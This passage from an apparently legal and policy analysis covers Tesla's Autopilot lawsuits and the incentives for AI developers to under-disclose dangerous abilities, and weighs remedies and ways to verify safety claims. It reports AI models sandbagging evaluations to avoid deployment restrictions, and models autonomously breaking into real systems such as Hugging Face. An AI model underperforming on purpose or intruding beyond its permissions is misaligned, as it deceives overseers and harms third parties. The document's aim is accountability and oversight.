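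The punitive award may be easier to attack than the finding of liability. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or else cut punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million, based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of compensatory damages. Tesla had argued to Bloom that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of that share.

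### California's finding on the product names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected to Tesla's advertising from May 2021 onwards. Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and wrote that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then or in December 2025, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

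After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The judge wrote that Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. Tesla had objected that the DMV had known about the names for years.

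On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would avoid suspension.

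### Why the investors lost

Investors accused Tesla and Musk of misleading them between 2019 and 2023 about the technology's safety, abilities and progress. A trial court dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The decision sets no precedent. The court found that the investors had not adequately alleged a false statement of any of three kinds:

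- **Safety:** Tesla had said that the technology needed "a fully attentive driver". The court therefore read Musk's claims as saying that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it, not that the car was safer by itself.
- **Capability:** Musk had called the system "capable of zero intervention drives". The court did not take this to mean full autonomy, because he had also said that he still had to intervene.
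- **Timing:** At least four of Musk's eight predictions were opinions under *Omnicare*, and the investors had not shown that he disbelieved them.

The investors also failed to show intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness. Tesla had repeatedly warned them that development might take longer than planned. Musk had sold many shares, but he might have needed the money to buy Twitter. In January 2026, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

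This decision doesn't contradict Bloom's. Much of the marketing she discussed dated from 2016 and 2017, before the period in the investors' suit. She was also asking what an average driver might believe, not whether Musk had lied.

### The buyers' class action

Car buyers are suing separately over Tesla's promises about self-driving. In August 2025 a judge let some of them sue as a class, with a few representing many, but only over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, explains that thousands of people a month had viewed the web page and blog post containing this claim, so the judge could infer that the class had been exposed to it. Musk's prediction of a cross-country drive did not qualify because he had made it only four times and it had attracted little attention.

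By the start of September 2026, Tesla had asked the Ninth Circuit to decertify the classes, arguing that nothing proved every member had seen the statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The court does not appear to have ruled. A win for Tesla could also help AI developers, because few customers open a system card, so it would be hard to show that a whole class had read one.

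### Comparing the four challenges

| Challenger | Who had to rely on the claim? | What did the challenger have to prove? | What difference did Tesla's warnings make? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash victims | Nobody, for the claims that reached the jury | A defect that helped cause the harm, plus gross negligence or intentional misconduct for punitive damages | They did not prevent liability | $243 million, under appeal |
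| California DMV | Nobody in particular | Misleading advertising | Adding "Supervised" resolved the complaint about one name | Tesla changed its marketing |
| Investors | The case ended before this mattered | A false or misleading statement, made with intent or deliberate recklessness | They helped defeat both parts of the claim | Dismissed |
| Buyers | The class must have been exposed to the claim | A claim important enough to matter to a reasonable buyer, among other things | Not yet decided | Awaiting a ruling on the classes |

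Tesla's warnings helped most against the investors and much less against the victims, who had bought nothing from Tesla.

The marketing also helped the victims more as evidence than as a promise, but they still needed experts to identify a defect in the car and link it to the crash. That link was open to dispute, since one of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

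### Whether the new wording helped

Tesla now calls its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek. It then replaced the $8,000 one-time purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription.

The new name is more accurate because it makes clear that drivers must supervise the car. But it still begins with the claim that the DMV found misleading, followed by a qualification in brackets that negates most of it. The subscription may do more to make Tesla's claims accurate because, as Electrek points out, a company that charges by the month doesn't have to promise that the car will one day drive itself. The buyers' suit is based on a similar promise.

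There is less reason to think that the new wording makes driving safer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. But Cummings admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users. McGee heard five warnings on his last drive and still reached for his phone, so a different name might not have changed his behaviour. Comparing crash rates before and after the change would not show whether the wording had an effect, because Tesla changed which software it sold at about the same time.

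The new wording should make some lawsuits harder to win. A new customer will struggle to claim that Tesla promised a car that needs no driver, and Tesla can argue that an average driver now expects less. People who bought cars under the old names keep whatever claims they had.

The word "Supervised" helps Tesla much less against a claim of defective design, because a car that lets an inattentive driver continue will do so whatever the feature is called. The word also shows that Tesla knows the car needs watching, so a plaintiff can ask why Tesla didn't do more to make sure someone was watching. Regulators who want safer driving would probably achieve more by making Tesla limit each feature to the roads it was designed for, which Tesla did not do even when it recalled cars over Autopilot in 2023.

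## Why developers may claim too little, and rules that could prevent it

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may benefit from claiming too little, whereas Tesla got into trouble for claiming too much about its cars. Disclosing the ability commits the developer to paying for safeguards and gives evidence to anyone who later sues. Staying silent benefits the developer when a court is unlikely to find the harm foreseeable without the developer's own statements. The best remedy is probably a combination of three rules. Developers would have to test for a few dangerous abilities, courts would presume that developers could foresee harm from any of those abilities they neither tested for nor disclosed, and honest disclosure would earn some legal protection.

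### What honesty costs

Suppose the developer of the imaginary coding agent concludes from informal trials that the agent can break into well-defended networks, and nobody outside the company knows. There is a 2% chance that a criminal will use this ability to cause $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. Safeguards costing $5 million would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $5 million. They would prevent $15 million of expected harm for $5 million, so under Judge Hand's formula a reasonable developer would install them.

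Assume that the developer can't announce the ability without also installing the safeguards, and that once it has announced the ability, a court is certain to hold it liable for any harm. Its expected costs are:

- Disclosure with safeguards: $5 million + (0.5% × $1 billion) = $10 million
- Silence without safeguards: r × (2% × $1 billion) = r × $20 million

Here r is the chance that a court finds the harm foreseeable anyway and makes the developer pay. The two costs are equal when r is 0.5, and silence is cheaper when r is lower. If r is 0.2, silence costs the developer $4 million, and other people bear the remaining $16 million.

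Disclosure looks better if adequate safeguards clear the developer of carelessness, as they should in a negligence case. Disclosing then costs only the $5 million for the safeguards, and staying silent is cheaper only when r is below 0.25. But the developer can't be sure that a jury looking back at a disaster will consider its safeguards adequate.

The developer could also install the safeguards and tell nobody. If disclosure makes liability certain, this costs $5 million + r × $5 million, which is less than disclosure at any r below 1. It also costs less than doing nothing once r exceeds one third. A greater risk of losing in court can therefore lead a developer to fix a problem but not to warn anyone. That is much better than doing nothing, but the hospital still doesn't learn that it should strengthen its own defences.

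Small fines barely change this calculation. Even if California were certain to impose SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million on a silent developer, the break-even value of r would fall only from 0.5 to 0.45. A developer's inability to pay matters more. A start-up with $200 million can't lose more than that, so disclosure costs it $6 million, while silence costs it at most $4 million even if it is sure to lose in court.

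There is some evidence that developers feel this pressure. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. The pressure he described came from the prospect of slowing down while competitors continued, so it would exist even if nobody sued.

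### Why the market doesn't force disclosure

Economists have long argued that sellers of good products have reasons to reveal what they know. The simplest is that favorable information attracts buyers, so a developer whose agent rarely destroys data will want customers to know that.

Warranties can make such a claim believable. Michael Spence (1977) and Sanford Grossman (1981) showed how a seller can signal quality by promising to pay if its product fails, because the promise costs sellers of bad products more. Suppose one developer's agent destroys data in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a competitor's does so in 1 of every 500, and each loss costs $400. Over 10,000 tasks, a promise to cover every loss costs the first developer $400 and the second $8,000. If customers will pay $1,000 extra for the promise, only the first developer can afford to make it.

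Grossman and Paul Milgrom (1981) also showed that buyers can force disclosure by assuming the worst of sellers who stay silent. Suppose four developers' agents destroy data in 1, 2, 3 and 4 of every 1,000 tasks. If no developer publishes its rate, buyers expect the average, 2.5, so the developer with a rate of 1 gains by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 3 from the rest, so the developer with a rate of 2 publishes too, and then the one with a rate of 3 does for the same reason. Only the developer with a rate of 4 stays silent, and buyers can infer that its agent is the worst.

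This argument holds only if buyers can check what sellers publish, notice when a seller has left something out, and know that the seller has the missing information. If a developer might not have run a test, buyers can't safely take its silence as a sign of bad results. A developer that ran the test and got bad results can therefore stay silent and look the same as one that never ran it.

The argument that buyers will punish a silent developer fails more completely for harm to third parties. A hospital attacked by a criminal using the model isn't buying the agent, so it can't punish the developer by paying less or going elsewhere. The agent's buyers lose little or nothing from the attack. Some may want the ability, because an agent that can break into networks is probably also good at finding faults in their own software. A warranty doesn't help the hospital either, since it compensates only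 the buyer, and the buyer's agent is working as it should.

These theories therefore predict that developers will be fairly open about defects that hurt their customers, such as those that cause data loss, and much less open about abilities that hurt strangers. Market pressure will encourage statement B more than statement C.

### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish whatever they know about their models' dangers is the obvious remedy, but it may discourage them from investigating those dangers. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) identified this drawback in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Mandatory disclosure is clearly better if firms already have the information, since consumers can use it. But firms choose how much to learn about their products' risks, and they learn more when they can keep unfavorable findings private. Voluntary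 disclosure can therefore be better for society.

Suppose a security test costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of a clean result, which would bring in $2 million of extra sales. A developer that is allowed to hide a bad result expects to gain $600,000 from testing (0.8 × $2 million − $1 million), so it runs the test. If it must publish a bad result and would lose $5 million by doing so, it expects to lose $400,000 from testing (0.8 × $2 million − 0.2 × $5 million − $1 million), so it doesn't run the test and nobody learns what the test would have shown.

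The working-paper version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006), extends the result to firms that are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the problem disappears, because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes gains nothing by hiding a risk. In the coding agent example, strict liability sets r to 1. The developer then pays an expected $20 million without safeguards and $10 million with them, whatever it publishes. This supports Paul Ohm's case for strict liability, except when the developer is a start-up that can't pay the damages.

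The benefit of voluntary disclosure is probably smaller for dangerous AI abilities than for ordinary product risks. When a developer finds that its agent is good at breaking into networks and says nothing, the test helps the public only if the developer adds safeguards. Polinsky and Shavell's result is a better argument for requiring testing as well as disclosure than for leaving disclosure voluntary. Compulsory testing would stop developers from avoiding bad news by not running the test, which SB 53 allows.

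### Ways to claim too little

A developer can under-claim without lying or staying completely silent, by publishing a long system card that admits almost nothing a court could use.

Developers can claim too little by using vague standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary on OpenAI's main safety policy, criticizes the policy for requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk without explaining how much is sufficient. It also notes that one threshold for biological weapons applies when a model helps "novices" create a known threat, which could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. With a threshold this vague, a developer can decide that its model falls below it, and that decision is hard to dispute.

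Blanket warnings have a similar effect to silence. A developer that publishes the same list of possible harms with every model has warned of the attack on the hospital, but hasn't revealed that this particular agent can carry one out.

A developer may also be able to avoid a rule by stating a narrow intended use for its model, much as a wellness label can keep a health product out of FDA regulation. Gallagher describes how xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, then a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as an agent, since it acts as well as talks. A developer could go further and call its model a coding tool in the system card while advertising it as a general-purpose assistant.

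Weak tests are harder to detect, because the developer can report the results truthfully. It can give the model too few attempts, withhold useful tools or test the wrong version. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever a model improved materially. When asked about them, Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, according to Gallagher, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations before launch.

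A model can also make its own test scores too low. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned that a poor result would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment. A developer that took the low score at face value would claim too little in good faith. Refusals to answer can also make a model look less capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to count refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

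Developers can also write a separate policy for legal compliance. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published one instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher argues that this left Anthropic's strongest commitments voluntary and its legally binding ones vague.

Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, and a critic could read some of these episodes more kindly. But they all arose because each company wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided whether it had complied.

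### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 led to the most detailed public argument so far about whether a developer had followed its own safety policy. OpenAI was open about the main danger, with Sam Altman calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. The argument was about a second ability, which OpenAI said the model lacked.

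According to the system card, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking tests. In one test, it solved 80% of the scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level, but treated it as High because the company could not rule that out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table that describes the risk at each level of capability and lists the required safeguards. For High cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", which means heavy use of the model inside OpenAI. The concern is that a model good at hacking could get around the company's own monitoring. The risk description introduces this danger with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy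 is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. It read a High rating for cybersecurity as enough to require them, because the safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

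OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

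The wording favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put one condition in the safeguards column, that the internal deployment be large-scale, and could have added autonomy as a second. The 2025 commentary also notes that OpenAI listed a lack of autonomy among the arguments it could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment were sufficient. That suggests a lack of autonomy was a way to meet the requirement rather than a reason to skip it.

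OpenAI's reading fits the framework's purpose, however, because the framework describes the danger as arising from both abilities together. The best support for that reading comes from the same commentary, which had already found it unclear whether autonomy was also necessary. The commentary was otherwise severely critical of OpenAI, and it appeared months before anyone had a stake in the answer. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote after the release that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

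The evidence on autonomy was weak on both sides. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card also described the model's results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that a US government evaluator had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But the security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios, and improved autonomy doesn't prove that the model had reached the level in OpenAI's definition.

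OpenAI assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed the model lacked autonomy because it could not measure that properly. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report.

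SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it doesn't expressly excuse a failure to follow the framework. OpenAI could have avoided much of the problem by clarifying the policy before the release, as the law allows.

### What happened afterwards

In February, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Later events have made OpenAI's position on autonomy harder to maintain for its newer models.

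In July, two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). His question is fair, but the autonomy of those models doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

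Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Even Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could be sure whether the flaws in the attack qualified.

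OpenAI soon made a far more candid disclosure. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming Astra model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. The monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

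The Astra announcement shows that a developer will sometimes disclose a dangerous ability even when doing so considerably hurts its own interests. But OpenAI made the announcement weeks after an attack had drawn the attention of regulators around the country. Silence would have been unusually risky then, which corresponds to a higher r in the example. By making the announcement, OpenAI also told customers that Astra was very capable.

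In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during 2026. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements, and had promised in it to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the new framework explained how its existing practices matched regulatory requirements. This accusation looks stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier.

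California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, after an investigation that included a subpoena announced by the California Department of Justice (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. It also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

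These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. If the state wins, though, other developers will learn that their years of warnings about the danger still count even if they say little about one model. That would raise r and make silence less attractive. It might also lead new companies never to issue such warnings.

### Testing the remedies

Each proposed rule changes one of the costs in the coding agent example. Suppose r is 0.2 without any new rule, and disclosure still makes liability certain unless a rule changes that. The values of r below are invented, but they show which choice each rule encourages.

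| Rule | Silence, no safeguards | Safeguards, no disclosure | Disclosure and safeguards | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule (r = 0.2) | $4 million | $6 million | $10 million | Silence |
| Presumed foreseeability (r = 0.8) | $16 million | $9 million | $10 million | Quiet safeguards |
| Use inferred from marketing (r = 0.2) | $4 million | $6 million | $10 million | Silence |
| Minimum tests (r = 0.6) | $12 million | $8 million | $10 million | Quiet safeguards |
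| Safe harbour (r = 0.2) | $4 million | $6 million | $5 million | Silence |
| Presumption and safe harbour (r = 0.8) | $16 million | $9 million | $5 million | Disclosure |

**Presuming foreseeability.** If a developer had neither properly tested for a dangerous ability nor made a specific claim about it, a court would presume that harm from that ability was foreseeable. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that no reasonable test would have found the ability. This rule is narrower than Rane's proposal to presume that AI behaviour in general is unpredictable.

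The presumption removes most of the advantage of not testing. It should apply only to a published list of abilities, such as breaking into networks or helping to make biological weapons, because no developer can test for everything. A blanket warning or a token test must not be enough to escape it. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but that is easy in this case because $5 million of safeguards would have prevented $15 million of expected harm.

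On these figures, the developer installs the safeguards but does not disclose, because disclosure costs $1 million more. A fine for non-disclosure of slightly over $1 million would be enough to make it disclose, if the fine were certain. Small penalties like those in SB 53 could therefore matter once another rule has removed most of the incentive not to disclose.

**Inferring use from marketing** is mainly useful when a developer's advertising contradicts its narrow statement of intended use. It does nothing in the example, because the developer doesn't advertise the agent's ability to break into networks. It would matter if the developer also sold the agent as a security tester that "finds the holes before criminals do".

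**Minimum tests.** A legal duty to test directly addresses the problem that Polinsky and Shavell identified. It also creates records that a plaintiff can demand, which is why r rises in the table. If an outside evaluator ran the tests and published the results, the developer could not withhold them.

The quality of the test then becomes critical. If the rule requires only 20 attempts, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of failing them all. Courts might then treat the clean result as proof of care, and the developer would be better protected than if it had never tested. The rule should specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, and a technical body should revise them often. It should also require developers to account for the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's framework has a sensible way to do this, which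 is to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do if it tried.

**A safe harbour for candid disclosure.** Under this rule, a developer that discloses the ability and installs adequate safeguards isn't liable for any remaining harm. Disclosure then costs the developer only $5 million, but silence still costs less, at $4 million. The safe harbour alone therefore fails to encourage disclosure when r is low, which is when the public most needs it. It works well alongside the presumption, which makes silence expensive.

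The drawback is that the hospital would bear its own losses in the 0.5% of cases where the safeguards fail, although it had no part in the bargain. A weaker protection might be fairer. Courts could bar plaintiffs from using the disclosure to prove foreseeability, much as they exclude evidence of warnings that a company adds after an accident. The hospital could still sue using other evidence. If r were 0.2 without the disclosure, honesty would cost the developer $6 million ($5 million + 0.2 × $5 million), while silence would cost $16 million under the presumption. However, this protection would give up the evidence effect for exactly the developers who were most honest.

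Another useful rule would be to interpret ambiguous claims against the developer that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance contracts. OpenAI would then have gained nothing from the unclear wording in its framework. Companies would probably write clearer policies, though perhaps also shorter ones.

### Penalising errors in both directions

The remedies so far punish silence or reward disclosure, but they don't stop a developer from publishing a probability that is too low. In statement C, the developer gives a 5% chance that users will discover the agent's ability within a year. If the developer really believes the chance is 30%, one discovery won't prove that it lied.

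Weather forecasters have a way to deal with this. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by the square of their error. A regulator could turn the score into a fine:

penalty = k(p − x)²

Here p is the probability the developer stated, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and k is an amount of money that sets the size of the fine. The penalty applies to over-claims as well as under-claims, so a developer that states 90% pays a large fine if the event doesn't happen.

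If the developer's true belief is q, it expects to pay:

k × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = k × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

The developer can change only the first term on the right, (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so it minimizes its expected penalty by stating what it believes. If it believes the probability is 30%, its expected penalty is 0.21k for stating 30% and 0.2725k for stating 5%. The understatement adds 0.0625k, which is k times the square of the 25-point gap.

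Suppose the developer gains $5 million by stating 5%, because the lower figure lets it avoid installing the safeguards. The increase in the expected penalty, 0.0625k, outweighs that gain only if k exceeds $80 million. If fines were capped at $1 million, as in SB 53, k could not exceed that cap, and the understatement would add at most $62,500 to the expected penalty.

A penalty this large would be expensive even for honest developers, because the outcome is uncertain. At k = $80 million, a developer that honestly states a 30% chance that users will discover the ability would pay $39.2 million if they do and $7.2 million if they don't, for an expected penalty of $16.8 million. Few companies would volunteer for this, so the forecast would have to be compulsory. A regulator could reduce the burden by subtracting the penalty that an independent expert's forecast would have incurred. A developer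 that matched the expert would then pay nothing, and an honest forecast would still minimize its expected payment, because it can't change the expert's forecast.

The penalty also does little to deter small understatements. If the $5 million gain grows evenly as the stated figure falls from 30% to 5%, the developer does best at k = $80 million by stating 17.5%, which gains it $2.5 million and adds only $1.25 million to its expected penalty. Thresholds make this worse. If the law required safeguards at forecasts above 10%, a developer that believed 12% could state 10%, save $5 million and add just $32,000 to its expected penalty. A regulator should therefore avoid attaching a large cost to a single cut-off.

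### When the developer controls the outcome

The scheme fails if the developer can influence whether anyone discovers the ability. The developer could ban users who probe the agent's hacking skills, refuse access to outside researchers, or pay people to keep quiet if they find the ability. If these measures cut the chance of a reported discovery from 30% to 5%, the developer can truthfully state 5%.

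Its expected penalty falls to 0.0475k, or $3.8 million at k = $80 million. An honest developer that let researchers look would expect to pay $16.8 million. Suppression saves $13 million in expected penalties plus the $5 million for safeguards, and the savings grow as k rises. The agent is still as capable as before. A criminal who finds the ability has no reason to report it, so others may not learn of it until the attack on the hospital.

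Some of the same measures can make people safer. Blocking users who try to attack networks stops criminals as well as researchers, and a developer that does this well deserves a lower forecast. The outcome in statement C doesn't show whether a developer has contained the danger or only hidden it.

A better forecast would be about the ability itself, giving the chance that the agent passes an outside evaluator's test, as the reworded claim about Astra does. The developer could not lower that chance by silencing its users. But the evaluator would need access to the model without its usual filters, and the developer would have to keep the exact version it had sold.

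## Checking claims after deployment

After release, customers' results can show whether a developer's claims about its model were accurate. But a tester needs records of tens of thousands of tasks to check statement B, that the imaginary coding agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The developer holds most of those records, so outsiders depend on what it keeps and shares.

### From a published claim to a verdict

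A fair check of statement B has six steps:

1. **Preserve the claim and the model.** A customer or a public archive saves the system card as it read on release day. The developer stores the exact version of the agent that the card describes, with its standing instructions, tools and safety filters.
2. **Define the test.** Before seeing any results, the tester writes down what counts as a task and what counts as destroyed data. If the agent deletes a folder and the customer restores it from a backup ten minutes later, the two sides may disagree about whether that was a loss.
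3. **Sample.** The tester picks tasks at random from everything customers did in a set period, not just from the tasks they complained about.
4. **Compare.** The tester counts the losses and compares the rate with the claim.
5. **Allow for error.** Bad luck can make a good agent look unreliable, and missing reports can make an unreliable one look good.
6. **Decide who bears the remaining doubt.** Some results neither confirm nor refute the claim, but a court or regulator still has to decide the case.

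### What the numbers can prove

A run of 30,000 representative tasks with no losses supports statement B with 95% confidence. This means that an agent right at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20, not that the statement has a 95% chance of being true.

Good agents often fail this test too. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 40,000, four times better than promised, would still destroy data at least once in 30,000 tasks about 53% of the time. A longer test can allow for a few losses and give the same confidence:

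| Losses allowed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |
| 10 | 169,600 |

The tester must choose a row before starting. A friendly tester who adds tasks after each loss until the figures look good will pass too many bad agents, and a hostile one who stops during an unlucky run will fail too many good ones.

Refuting the claim also takes a large number of tasks. Under statement B, a million tasks should produce at most 100 losses on average. If there are 150, the claim is almost certainly false. Chance typically moves a count that averages 100 by about 10 (the square root of 100), and an agent right at the limit would have 150 or more losses in only about two of every million such tests.

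That calculation assumes the losses are independent. If one customer's faulty server caused 90 of the 150, the tester has seen one problem 90 times, and the evidence against the claim is much weaker.

With 110 losses in a million tasks, the result is unclear, because an agent whose true loss rate is exactly at the limit would have at least that many about 17% of the time. Who should bear the uncertainty depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether the developer may keep advertising the figure could reasonably require the developer to show with 95% confidence that it is true, since the developer chose the number and has the data. A customer who sues normally has to show only that the claim was more likely false than true.

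These standards can produce different answers from the same data. Suppose a customer finds 5 losses in 40,000 tasks, where the claim allows 4. An agent with a true loss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have 5 or more losses 37% of the time, so a statistician would not call the claim refuted. But if every possible rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true rate is above 1 in 10,000 would be about 79%, and a court might side with the customer. If the developer can produce records of 30,000 comparable tasks without a loss, that chance falls to about 30%, which could decide the case in the developer's favor.

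A customer who proves the claim false may still lose the case without showing reliance on it. If a system causes 150 losses instead of the promised 100, only a third of the losses are in excess of the claim, so any one customer's loss would probably have happened even if the claim had been true.

### Losses that nobody reports

Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample because customers may not report every loss. Suppose a developer promises no more than 100 losses in a million tasks, and customers report 60. If they report only 40% of losses, the true number is about 150 and the claim is false.

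A tester can estimate the reporting rate from the agent's logs. If the logs of 200,000 randomly chosen tasks show 30 losses, and customers reported 12 of them, the estimated rate is 40%. Twelve reports are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the number of complaints understates the number of losses.

Developers can also overlook failures in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for the nonprofit evaluator METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic could correct its count only because it had kept the transcripts. It then scanned about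 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other incident as serious.

An unrepresentative sample can mislead even when the tester sees every loss. Suppose the agent destroys data in 1 in 50,000 routine edits but 1 in 1,000 database jobs. If 10% of customers' tasks are database jobs, the overall rate is:

(0.9 × 1/50,000) + (0.1 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1.2 in 10,000

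Statement B is then false. But if database jobs make up only 1% of the test, the tester will measure about 0.3 in 10,000 and conclude that the agent is three times better than promised. A tester who knows the mix of customers' work can correct for this by measuring each kind of task separately and weighting the results to match.

### When an honest claim fails a later test

A later test can contradict a claim that was accurate when the developer made it. One common reason is that the testers used a different elicitation method, such as giving the model different tools or a different amount of computing time.

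Suppose a model scores 100% on a reasoning test with a setup adapted for it and 70% with the standard one. Both scores can be correct. A customer who builds a similar setup might get a result near 100%, while one who uses the model as it comes should expect something closer to 70%. A system card that gave only the 100% score would need to describe the adapted setup.

A dispute over OpenAI's o3 model also involved a change of version. In December 2024, OpenAI said the model had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger setup or a different set of problems. OpenAI said it had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The December figure may well have been accurate, but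 anyone who took it as a description of the product would have greatly overestimated the product's performance.

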